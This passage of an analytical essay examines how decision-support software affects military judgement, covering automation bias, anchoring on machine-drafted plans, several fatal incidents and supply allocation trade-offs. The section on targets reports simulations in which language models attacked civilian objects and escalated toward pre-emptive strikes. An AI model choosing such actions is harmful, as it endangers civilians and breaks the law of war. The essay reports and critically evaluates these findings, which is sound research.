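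In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with an expert system that gave them varying degrees of control, and then the system failed. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They understood the situation less well, although they perceived its basic facts just as well. Endsley and Kiris attributed the decline mainly to participants passively receiving answers instead of working them out.

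In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, so people must handle the hardest cases with the least practice. *The Impact of Automated Planning Aids on Situational Awareness*, a thesis on monitoring uncrewed vehicles, notes that operators often have to intervene when something unexpected happens.

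Greater accuracy makes the problem worse because officers who check find errors less often. If each check takes three minutes, an officer finds one error per hour of checking when the system is 95 per cent accurate, but only one every five hours when it is 99 per cent accurate. When people do check, they are also more likely to miss something rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30 per cent of targets that appeared in one image in a hundred.

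If a system with accuracy *a* produces *N* outputs, and people catch a share *c* of its errors, then:

$$\text{uncaught errors}=N(1-a)(1-c)$$

Suppose a system is 95 per cent accurate and officers catch 80 per cent of its errors. In 1,000 outputs, they miss 10 errors. If the system's accuracy improves to 99 per cent but the officers get bored and catch only 20 per cent of its errors, they miss 8. The system makes a fifth as many errors, but the headquarters acts on almost as many as before.

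Sometimes a person should stay out of the loop anyway. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes catapult launches from US aircraft carriers. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick and monitor the launch closely, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. In *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, an automated pilot that avoided enemy ships by itself suffered less damage than one that needed a person to intervene, although its missions took longer. But a catapult launch is short, repetitive and governed by physics, unlike a garrison's decision to fight or leave, so the Navy's experience is a poor guide to how closely an officer should follow the garrison.

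### The Vincennes, 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian identification code, but the crew reported a descending F-14 fighter.

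An operator had reported a military code that the airliner never sent. Fogarty thought the operator had probably left the equipment that reads these codes set to the airfield the airliner had just taken off from, so it picked up a signal from a military aircraft there. Once the crew had the label "F-14", some of them unconsciously distorted other information to fit it. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment" and thought stress and fixation on the task had contributed.

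The display made the mistake harder to correct. The large screens showed where the aircraft was but not its altitude. Officers had to read the altitude elsewhere and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, while his ship was manoeuvring hard in a gun battle. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended changing the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

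Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's description of the shootdown as algorithm aversion fits Fogarty's findings poorly. Aegis had measured the aircraft's movements correctly, but identifying it was largely the crew's job. Crew members misread and misreported the measurements, and the officers who needed the data had not perceived them, which differs from knowingly rejecting a machine's advice.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues found that experienced naval tactical officers also periodically lost situational awareness in simulations of intense coastal scenarios, and that existing displays served them badly. The researchers then built prototype displays based on how experts recognise and explain situations, and studied them with eight expert officers.

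The Vincennes incident supports clearer displays of reliable measurements, but it is a poor guide to machine learning because Aegis computed altitude from radar signals by fixed methods, and investigators could establish that the altitude was right. A learned classifier might itself have labelled the airliner an F-14, and a clearer display would then have spread the error faster.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

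During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Tornado looked to the Patriot crew like an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 looked like a ballistic missile.

A British board of inquiry found that the first battery's computer used generic criteria based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, and that the Tornado's flight met them. The aircraft's system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew had little access to the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats rather than to spot false alarms.

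A label such as "missile" makes an uncertain inference look like a fact. The crew could see the symbol on the screen without understanding that a friendly jet could produce it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the largely automatic way that Patriot units operated and called for more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training.

The board also noted that a system built for heavy missile attacks was badly suited to this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched only nine ballistic missile attacks. Even if the system misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alerts would be wrong. A crew trained mainly on real attacks would not expect so many false alarms.

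Because Patriot's classification rules were not machine-learned, the British board could examine the criteria and say which were too broad. Investigators might find a learned classifier's mistake much harder to explain. But a classifier trained on enough radar tracks might separate a Tornado from a missile better than the old rules did. The 2003 accidents can't show whether it would, but they do show that a human operator adds little without time, independent information or practice with false alarms.

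### Kabul, 2021

Analysts had far more time in Kabul, where American forces followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours on 29 August 2021. They decided that it carried a bomb for an attack on the airport and destroyed it with a drone strike, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver was an aid worker, and the containers that analysts had taken for explosives probably held water.

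Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who investigated the strike, blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport, and the people watching the video expected another attack. Said also found that a child was visible about two minutes before the strike, but only to someone looking for one.

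Watching for longer does not help much if each new observation fits either explanation equally well. In probability terms:

$$\text{final odds}=\text{starting odds}\times L_1\times L_2\times\cdots\times L_n$$

Each *L* is how much more likely an observation would be if the man were a bomber than if he were not. Visiting an office and loading containers are ordinary errands, so their *L* may be close to 1, and a hundred such observations would barely change the odds. But suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 10 that the man is a bomber and treats each of eight harmless stops as slightly suspicious, with an *L* of 1.5. The odds rise to about 2.6 to 1. The analyst's estimate is now worse than it was at the start, but the long surveillance makes it feel better supported than it is.

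Said recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to question the prevailing interpretation. This seems more useful than a sharper picture, although a sharper picture might have revealed the child. His public findings concern people interpreting video, so they cannot show whether image-recognition software would have helped. The software might have detected the child, but it might also have labelled the containers as explosives and given the analysts another reason to fire.

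### Checking routes and reading labels

Investigators examined these cases because people died, so the cases are weak evidence of how often displays and labels cause errors. Researchers can measure error rates in controlled experiments, although the tasks are much simpler.

Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, asked 247 online participants to check a program's plans for sending delivery trucks through regions of differing value. Participants saw four maps, with recommendations that earned 100, 80, 60 or 40 per cent of the best possible score. They could use the figures provided to find and repair the faults. They performed significantly worse with all three imperfect programs than with the perfect one, even though they trusted the worst program less. Frame and colleagues suggest that the program's first answer influenced participants even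 when they distrusted the program.

Part of this result almost follows from the task, because a perfect plan needs no correction. The experiment had no group that planned without help, so it cannot show that a poor program made people plan worse than they would have alone. Participants' average accuracy ranged from 72.5 to 76.9 per cent across the four maps. If they met the four programs equally often, the recommendations averaged 70 per cent, so checking probably made the plans slightly more accurate overall. The program's accuracy explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy on each of the first two maps, and had no significant relationship with it on the last two. Participants may have learned to rely on the programs less, but four maps are too few to be sure.

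The Australian experiment with labelled video resembled the decision in Kabul more closely. Its 81 trainee officers did no better with correct labels than with wrong ones or none. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe two rounds of the experiment in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a fuller account of the research. When the labels had no effect on the first 54 trainees, the researchers suspected that the video was too clear for anyone to need labels, so they darkened and blurred it for the other 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

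In the blurred round, trainees were more likely to say that labels had influenced them. When the label was correct, 37.7 per cent said it had helped. When it was wrong, 45.2 per cent said it had affected them negatively and 22.1 per cent said it had helped. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing one mistake. They were more confident in their own decisions in the blurred round, although they made more mistakes in it. Their confidence stayed very high even when they were wrong, which gave them little reason to consult a label.

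Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that in the clear round trainees were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have fired. But about half the strangers were armed, so those rates would give an overall accuracy of about 82.5 per cent, not 77.6. The numbers fit if instead 96.1 per cent of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were right, and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot.

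On that reading, the trainees were too ready to shoot. They shot about two in five of the unarmed strangers in the clear round and about half in the blurred one, while sparing very few armed ones. The researchers' statistical model supports this. It estimates that, in the clear round, trainees facing a wrongly labelled stranger in military clothing had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly if he held a rifle and a 32 per cent chance if he held an oddly shaped camera.

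### Whether judgement fades without practice

An officer who recognises a situation at a glance has usually seen many like it. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called this ability *coup d'œil*, the rapid grasp of a truth that others would miss or see only after long study. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that software threatens this ability, because commanders develop it by repeatedly making independent judgements and lose it if they habitually defer to a program.

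The mechanism is plausible, particularly for junior officers who would never acquire the skill. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's evidence is less convincing. They cite research that people accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong, which is far above the rates for both cadets and civilians in the West Point study. Researchers also cannot tell from acceptance rates whether a skill has declined. They would have to test the same people without the software.

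*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues, reports a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Those who stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation kept these skills better. A staff officer's work is more like the tasks the pilots struggled with than like handling the controls.

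The evidence from medicine is more direct. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the software before and after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The comparison covered only three months on each side, and changes in patients or workload might account for some of the drop, but it still suggests that experienced people can lose vigilance quickly.

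Commanders may be at greater risk of losing their skills than pilots or doctors. Pilots and doctors use their skills every week and often learn whether they were right, whereas most officers practise commanding large forces only in exercises. If the software is running in every exercise, they may never practise without it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues regard ethical judgement as a skill that can also weaken with disuse, though their experiment did not test this.

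Kahn replies, as other optimists do, that automation frees people for harder decisions. This is persuasive for skills that officers do not need for checking the software or working without it. Few headquarters would suffer if a captain forgot how to add up fuel returns by hand. But an officer who cannot interpret those returns may not notice when the program's plan will leave the tanks without fuel. Kahn's argument also depends on headquarters using the saved time for harder decisions, and on officers having learned enough from the routine work to make them.

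No published study appears to have followed military users of decision-support software for months or years to see whether their unaided judgement changes. After the briefing, the Australian trainees' session lasted about 20 minutes, and the online participants checked four maps. Trust fell in both experiments, but each lasted a single sitting, so neither can show whether officers who use a program daily would become more sceptical, more complacent or less able to manage without it.

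## How a machine's first plan shapes the options considered

Planning software can affect a decision before the commander sees any options, because it determines which plans the staff sees first and which it never sees. A staff that doubts a plan for taking the bridge can only compare it with other plans, which the same program may also have drafted, whereas a trainee who doubts the label on a video can watch the video again.

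### From an order to a ranked list

Software that drafts courses of action starts from a goal and a set of limits. For the bridge, a planner might enter the order to take it within three days, the position of each battalion, the number of boats and the fuel available. The program then generates candidate plans. Some programs search through combinations of units, routes and timings, while a language model writes plans as text, following patterns in its training documents and the instructions in its prompt. A well-built program discards plans that break a limit, scores the rest and shows the officer the best few:

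$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in G}S(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_j(a)\le b_j\ \text{for every } j$$

Here *G* is the set of plans the program generated, *S*(*a*) is the score of plan *a*, *c*ⱼ(*a*) is how much of resource *j* the plan uses, and *b*ⱼ is how much the division has.

Each of these terms depends on the planner's assumptions. If the planner types "take the bridge" when the division only needs the far bank, *G* may contain no plan that uses the ford. If 15 of the 40 boats are damaged and nobody has updated the figure, the program will accept a plan that needs 35. Nor will it apply a limit that nobody has entered. Scoring cannot add a plan that is missing from *G*, and an officer reading the ranked list cannot see that it is missing.

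The wording of a prompt can also affect the results, at least with language models. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, a Small Wars Journal article by an instructor and two students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, describes a trial in which a language model refereed a staff wargame. The team told the model to be impartial and gave it doctrine manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities. For the first course of action, they also gave it a prompt that detailed every friendly action. The results kept favouring the friendly side, and the staff had to correct them repeatedly.

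For the second course of action, the staff ran two copies of the model. One received the detailed prompt, and the other received only the main effort and the key tasks. The staff found the outcomes from the shorter prompt far more realistic. They think the extra detail constrained the model's reasoning, but a long account of what one side will do may also bias the result towards that side. A single comparison, judged by the people who ran it, can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, planners who describe their own plan in great detail may get a forecast that it will work.

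### The sprints at Nellis

In 2025, the US Air Force compared machine plans with human ones in three short trials with a squadron from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, AI systems in the third trial generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of those from the best system were "viable and tactically valid". Human planners typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

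Henley does not define that standard, say who judged the plans, or say whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. An article in War on the Rocks takes the phrase to mean essentially that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. If so, the test mostly checked whether plans stayed within the limits *b*ⱼ. It would show much less about whether they were the best plans, or whether the program had missed a better kind of plan.

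Computers ought to do well on such a test. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, explained that people and programs received the same 20 or so pages of documents, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, the people forgot or misremembered the figures. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. Remembering the figures would be an advantage in war as well.

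The trial also made the humans' task unusually hard. Its organisers deliberately stressed them and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also worked with unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data. A staff working on a familiar problem with its own systems would probably do better than 48 per cent, by an unknown margin.

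The 97 per cent figure came from one company's tool, whose developers had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form the software could use. They had therefore done some of the staff's work in advance, and the one-minute figure leaves out their time. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Henley gives no figure for the average tool or the best human team, either of which would allow a fairer comparison.

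The second sprint suggests how sensitive such scores are. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that some of the machine plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, like choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He blamed the schedule, which gave the developers only two weeks to build their tools.

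The Department of War gave a more favourable account of the same sprint, saying the software was about as accurate as humans. The two accounts are compatible if the humans made just as many mistakes. The department added that one adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. If so, a high score mainly shows that the developers thought of the factors that came up in the test. In the third sprint, the simulation still did not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The sprint was therefore a weak test of whether the tools had learned to match sensors to the weather.

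When most plans are viable, the staff has to find the rare one that would fail. If a human team drafts three plans, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, at least one is viable 86 per cent of the time, and the staff has to work out which. If a program drafts ten plans, each with an independent 97 per cent chance, all ten are viable only 74 per cent of the time, so about one set in four contains a plan that would fail among nine or so that would work. In practice, plans from one source tend to share flaws, so neither figure is exact. But people are poor at finding rare faults, as the research on visual search found, and a plan that fails because of a sensor looks much like one that works.

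The number of options makes checking them even harder. In the second sprint, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review the options for one problem. In practice the officer will read only the top few, so the scoring rule largely determines which options are considered.

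First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave the operators a solid starting point. This is compatible with 97 per cent viability, since a plan can stay within its limits and still need a good deal of work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that units could carry out. The Air Force held a larger follow-up in May 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends showed much faster decisions, but that analysis was still going on. There is little serious doubt that the tools save time, but it is much less clear how good the plans are by a standard that outsiders can inspect.

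### Anchoring on a starting point

Even a sound first plan can bias later judgements, an effect called anchoring. People tend to start from the first answer, adjust it until it seems acceptable, and stop too soon. A first plan also directs attention, because the staff look up facts that bear on it and neglect others.

A crude way to write the first effect is as a weighted average:

$$\text{final estimate}=(1-k)\times\text{own estimate}+k\times\text{first answer}$$

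Suppose a crossing needs 60 boats, and an officer working alone would have judged this correctly, but the officer first sees a plan that uses 40. If *k* is 0.5, the officer raises the number to 50, which corrects part of the error but still leaves the crossing ten boats short.

Anchoring can be harder to spot when the machine suggests a whole plan. A staff that receives a plan to cross a river upstream at night may debate the timing and the number of boats without asking whether to cross upstream at all. Ten plans can anchor a staff as firmly as one if they all use the same crossing point. Distrusting the program may not help much, since Frame and colleagues suspected that the first answer swayed even the truck-route planners who distrusted the program.

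Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe what looks like anchoring in a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The players were on a course for staff officers of theatre armies, the headquarters that run Army operations across a region. One team had Donovan, a planning system from Scale AI that ran the language model GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for solutions, and it recommended a plan that looked valid but did not account for limits on resources. The players took 30 minutes of play to realise this, and even then one of them deferred to the program, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in changing the plan.

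Two separate things seem to have gone wrong. Anchoring could explain why the team took half an hour to see the problem. The player's remark came after the flaw was known, which makes it a case of automation bias. But Donovan may not have been the cause, because the game had no matching team that planned without Donovan, and staffs can run out of supplies without a machine's help. At Nellis, about half the plans people made without a machine failed the viability test.

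The War College's other example is harder to interpret. On 1 July 2025, Army strategists on their basic course had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The model's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students eventually proposed, so it did not strongly anchor how aggressive their policy was. But neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan. The scenario had not mentioned it either, and the lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had left Taiwan out ever since it faded from the news.

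Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the omission of Taiwan to the model's inability to reason abductively, by which they mean making inferences about a situation with no precedent. Taiwan is a poor example of such a situation, because people have written about it for decades as a likely cause of war between China and the United States, and a large body of training text would include many of those discussions. More likely, the model stuck to a scenario that left Taiwan out, and nobody asked what was missing. The model does not seem to have caused the omission, since students were already making it, but it did not correct the omission either. That is a fair complaint about a tool that its supporters recommend as a source of new ideas.

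Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call the evidence from both exercises "anecdotal and experiential". It shows that a trained staff officer can defer to a program after learning that its plan is flawed, but not how often this happens or whether teams with the program do worse than teams without it.

### Asking a machine for proof

Once a staff has a favoured answer, it may use the software to defend it. Andrew Moore, a former AI adviser to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave an example in an interview. The Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club recounts it in an article that otherwise attacks the US military. In his example, a service member suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby has a military connection. He asks an AI system to find evidence for the idea instead of testing it. Within seconds, the system could return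 15,000 items that seem to support him, even though the house could still be the wrong one.

The system can produce this result without inventing anything. Suppose it searches a million records of vehicles, phone calls and visitors in the district, and 1.5 per cent of them would look suspicious to someone who already suspected the house. It would return about 15,000 items even if the household were innocent. If militants were using the house, they might add another 50. But chance could easily move the total by 100 or more in either direction, so the officer can learn almost nothing from the count about whether militants are there. In the odds formula used for the Kabul strike, *L* is close to 1 for a search that would return plenty of suspicious items either way.

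The items may not be independent either. A thousand reports can repeat one informant's guess, and an enemy who understands the system can plant that guess. War on the Rocks warns that an adversary could use decoy formations and spoofed signals to mislead a headquarters that has come to defer too much to its software, without tampering with the software.

Moore's officer could have used the same program much better. He could have asked what the records would contain if the pickup belonged to a builder, then checked whether they contained it. He could also have run the same search on twenty randomly chosen houses in the district. If each search had returned about 15,000 items, he would have learned within a few minutes that his evidence was worthless.

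### When the machine corrects the staff

People also anchor on their own first ideas, and software can help them reconsider. In the Staff College trial, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The model calculated that the battalion would keep 75 per cent of its combat power and that the enemy would fall to 40 per cent. The staff thought this was far too optimistic. When they requested an explanation, the model's output cited the aircraft and artillery supporting the attack, all of which the scenario made fully available. The staff realised they had tacitly assumed that this support would achieve little.

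They then reran the turn with weaker support. The friendly battalion's remaining combat power came out as follows.

| | Effective close air support | Marginal close air support |
|---|---|---|
| Effective artillery | 75% | 70% |
| Marginal artillery | 65% | 55% |

The team concluded that the model's original logic was sound, but the table shows only that its answers changed sensibly with the support available. A model that overrated the battalion from the start would produce the same pattern, with every figure too high. The trial also had no independent result, such as one from an established combat simulation, to check the 75 per cent against. The exchange still helped the staff by exposing an assumption that they could then examine. The danger is that a staff will accept the number along with the explanation, although the evidence supports only the explanation.

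A language model can explain something well and still produce an incorrect plan. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway found this in a wargame called Frontlines of Rasputitsa, held on 28 November 2025. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that language models first played the whole game by themselves and produced a coherent story with critical procedural failures. People then played alongside the models, which taught the rules well but followed them less accurately. In a third phase, the organisers rewrote the rules in structured formats, and the models followed them much better.

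Readers tend to judge a plan partly by its coherence, so a coherent plan that breaks the rules is a particularly strong anchor. The Joint Warfare Centre's first phase shows the risk of trusting a model's output because it reads well. The third phase is consistent with the result at Nellis, where the winning company had prepared its data carefully. Structured prompts made results worse at the Staff College, but those prompts spelled out one side's actions, whereas NATO structured the rules of the game, which bind both sides. A staff might reasonably give a model exact limits and a short statement of the plan.

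None of these exercises tested whether models understand why one plan succeeds and another fails. Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, tried to test this by giving language models and military officers the same ten descriptions of real battles. They removed names, dates and places so that the models could not recall what had happened. When asked whether each scenario resembled a known battle, the models guessed wrong every time. Doumanas and colleagues conclude that language models can offer valuable support within a process that people lead, but that handing command to them would be premature.

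They scored answers partly by how closely each matched what happened and the logic behind it. This is an unreliable standard, because a sound decision can still lose a battle. An officer or a model could lose marks for proposing something better than what the historical general did.

### The targets a language model proposes

Anchoring does the most harm when first answers are consistently biased in one direction. If a model's errors were random, some first plans would be too aggressive and others too cautious, and the damage would partly cancel out over many decisions. The War College students thought the first recommendation they received was far too aggressive, and other research suggests that this was not an isolated case. Doumanas and colleagues cite a study by Lamparth and others of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, in which language models generally chose similar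 strategies to human experts but tended more towards aggressive actions such as pre-emptive strikes.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured which targets models choose in simulated crises. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 acted for the nations involved in 90 simulations, each lasting many turns, across three regions. Drinkall counted attacks on civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and on dual-use objects, which have both civilian and military functions. A simulated casualty value measured how much civilian harm the models would tolerate.

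All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini-2.5's 0.90. The average casualty value of the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall infers that an armed force that picks a model is also picking a level of legal and moral risk, though the officer who buys the software may see the choice as technical.

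Casualty values rose over time, perhaps because the models drifted towards harsher choices, or perhaps because the simulated wars got worse and made harsher choices look necessary, as happens with people. Drinkall compared the models with one another, so his results don't show whether an army's officers would have chosen better. The models also acted without a human who could refuse their choices. In a decision-support system, LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes would be proposals, and the outcome would depend on how many of them the staff rejected.

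A biased first plan could mislead even a careful staff. An officer who receives a list of ten targets, two of them plainly unlawful, may remove those two and feel that the review has worked. The officer may then give less thought to whether the other eight are worth attacking than someone who had started without a list.

Drinkall tested off-the-shelf models released in 2024 and 2025, and he does not claim that his figures predict how systems adapted for military use will behave. Later models may also behave quite differently. The large gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is a reason to test each new model instead of assuming that it resembles the last one. Donovan ran on GPT-4o in the War College wargame, so the concern extends to software that a staff would use.

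### Drafting a human plan first

Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that people spend time thinking about a problem before they ask a machine about it. In the strictest form of this practice, the staff writes down its own plan, including the resources it needs and the assumptions behind it, before anyone sees the machine's. The staff then considers its own plan first and can compare the machine's plan with it.

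The exercises give this remedy some support, mostly indirect. The strongest support comes from the Staff College's third turn, when the planners had a firm expectation of how the battle would go, so the model's figure of 75 per cent surprised them and they asked why. Without that expectation, they might have copied the number into the plan. But the planners themselves had made the hidden assumption, so being human did not make their first judgement more reliable. It helped because it disagreed with the model's result and they decided to investigate the disagreement.

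The War College wargame suggests that delaying use of the machine is not enough. The team started without it but still adopted its flawed plan as soon as they could. Wilcox and Metcalf do not say whether the players had written a plan by then. People who have only talked about a problem may be glad to accept a machine's answer. A written list of available ships and ammunition would have given the players something to check Donovan's plan against.

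The Taiwan exercise shows that changing the order in which people and the machine work cannot fix an oversight they share, because each will still seem to confirm the other. To catch it, a staff would need somebody with different knowledge, or an explicit instruction to both the people and the machine to list what the scenario leaves out.

Drafting options before seeing the program's also takes time. If a staff takes 19 minutes to draft its options and the program takes one, a staff that drafts first needs 20 minutes and has saved nothing. That hardly matters for the bridge, with three days to plan, but a missile attack leaves no time for it. One compromise is for a few officers to draft a plan while the program drafts another, which saves time but uses people that short-handed planning cells may not have. Another is for the staff to write down only the main effort, the scarcest resource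 and the assumption most likely to be wrong. The Staff College team had little more than a gut feeling to go on, and that was enough to prompt their questions.

A human draft can also become an anchor. Officers who have argued for a plan in front of their colleagues may defend it against a better one from the machine, which would be algorithm aversion even if they felt justified. No group in West Point's aircraft task saw the advice before recording an answer, so the task can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice or makes them too slow to accept good advice.

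None of the planning exercises compared teams that drafted first with teams that saw the machine's plan first. The War College's account of anchoring is based on one team. A fair trial would assign teams at random to one order or the other, plant a known flaw in some of the machine's plans, and count how many final plans kept the flaw and how many sound machine plans the teams rejected. To detect a drop from half to a quarter in the share of teams that kept the flaw, researchers would need about 58 teams in each group at the usual statistical standards.

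## Supply and maintenance: whose priorities the software applies

A program that drafts plans for the bridge discards any plan that needs more fuel, boats or ammunition than the division has. Supply and maintenance staffs provide the figures for what the division has. They use their own decision-support software mainly to predict which parts will fail and how much units will consume, and to work out who should get scarce supplies.

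### Predicting failures and demand

Mechanics can wait for a part to break, or they can replace parts on a fixed schedule and throw some away with months of life left. With predictive maintenance, a program estimates wear from data such as a gearbox's vibration, so that mechanics can replace the part shortly before it would fail. *Military Readiness*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says that the Pentagon issued a policy on the method in 2002 but that the services made limited progress until recently. The Army started with Apache helicopters in 2005 and had equipped 65 per cent of its Chinooks for it by early 2022, according to Military Times' *US Army turns to predictive maintenance to cut mishaps* (2023). GAO found that the method can work but that the services had not properly evaluated its performance.

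A maintenance alert looks like a pure prediction, but it also depends on how much risk somebody has decided to accept. In the simplest case, mechanics should replace a part when

$$p>\frac{C_r}{C_f}$$

where *p* is the chance that the part fails before the next inspection, *C*ᵣ is the cost of replacing it now and *C*_f is the cost of a failure. Suppose replacing a gearbox grounds a helicopter for two days, and the army considers a failure in flight as bad as losing 200 days of flying. Mechanics should then replace the gearbox once its chance of failure passes 1 per cent. On the night of the river crossing, two days without the helicopter might matter ten times as much, which raises the threshold to 10 per cent. A gearbox with a 3 per cent chance of failing would stay on the ground in an ordinary week and fly that night, although the prediction is the same. The crew's lives are part of *C*_f,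 so whoever sets the threshold decides how much danger they face.

Demand forecasts depend on what the units will be doing. A program trained on data from a quiet month will underestimate how much ammunition an attack uses, unless planners have entered the planned attack into the program.

### A hundred tonnes for two units

Suppose a headquarters can send a total of 100 tonnes of ammunition to two units, A and B, which each need 80 tonnes. Enemy fire destroys 10 per cent of shipments to A and 40 per cent of shipments to B. If the headquarters sends *x* tonnes to A and the rest to B, A receives 0.9*x* tonnes and B receives 0.6(100 − *x*) tonnes.

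A program that maximises total delivery fills A first, because more of each tonne sent there arrives. It sends A 88.9 tonnes, of which 80 arrive, and B the other 11.1, of which about 7 arrive. A program that equalises delivery sends A 40 tonnes and B 60, so each unit receives 36 (0.9 × 40 = 0.6 × 60).

| Objective | A receives | B receives | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver as much as possible | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 |
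| Deliver equal amounts | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Send equal amounts | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Supply B first | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Each row correctly solves the problem somebody set, but computing can't show which problem was the right one. Under the first rule, B gets 7 tonnes and might have to retreat or surrender. If a unit needs 50 tonnes to hold its ground, equal deliveries of 36 tonnes may lose both positions, however fair they seem. Equal delivery also puts more trucks on the dangerous road. About 28 tonnes are lost on the way, compared with 13 under the first rule, and drivers may die. If B is holding the bridge while A guards a quiet flank, the commander may well prefer the last row.

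Planners could give each unit a weight and have the program maximise the weighted total, but the result can be very sensitive to the weights. The program meets A's needs first as long as a tonne at B counts for less than 1.5 times a tonne at A, but sends everything to B once the ratio is just above 1.5. A small change in a weight that a technician entered months ago could therefore cut A's supply from 80 tonnes to nothing.

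The objective also affects which other measures seem worthwhile. An escort that halved the losses on B's road would add about 13 tonnes to total deliveries under the equal-delivery rule, but only about 2 under the rule that maximises the total. A staff that saw only the second figure might reasonably send the escort elsewhere.

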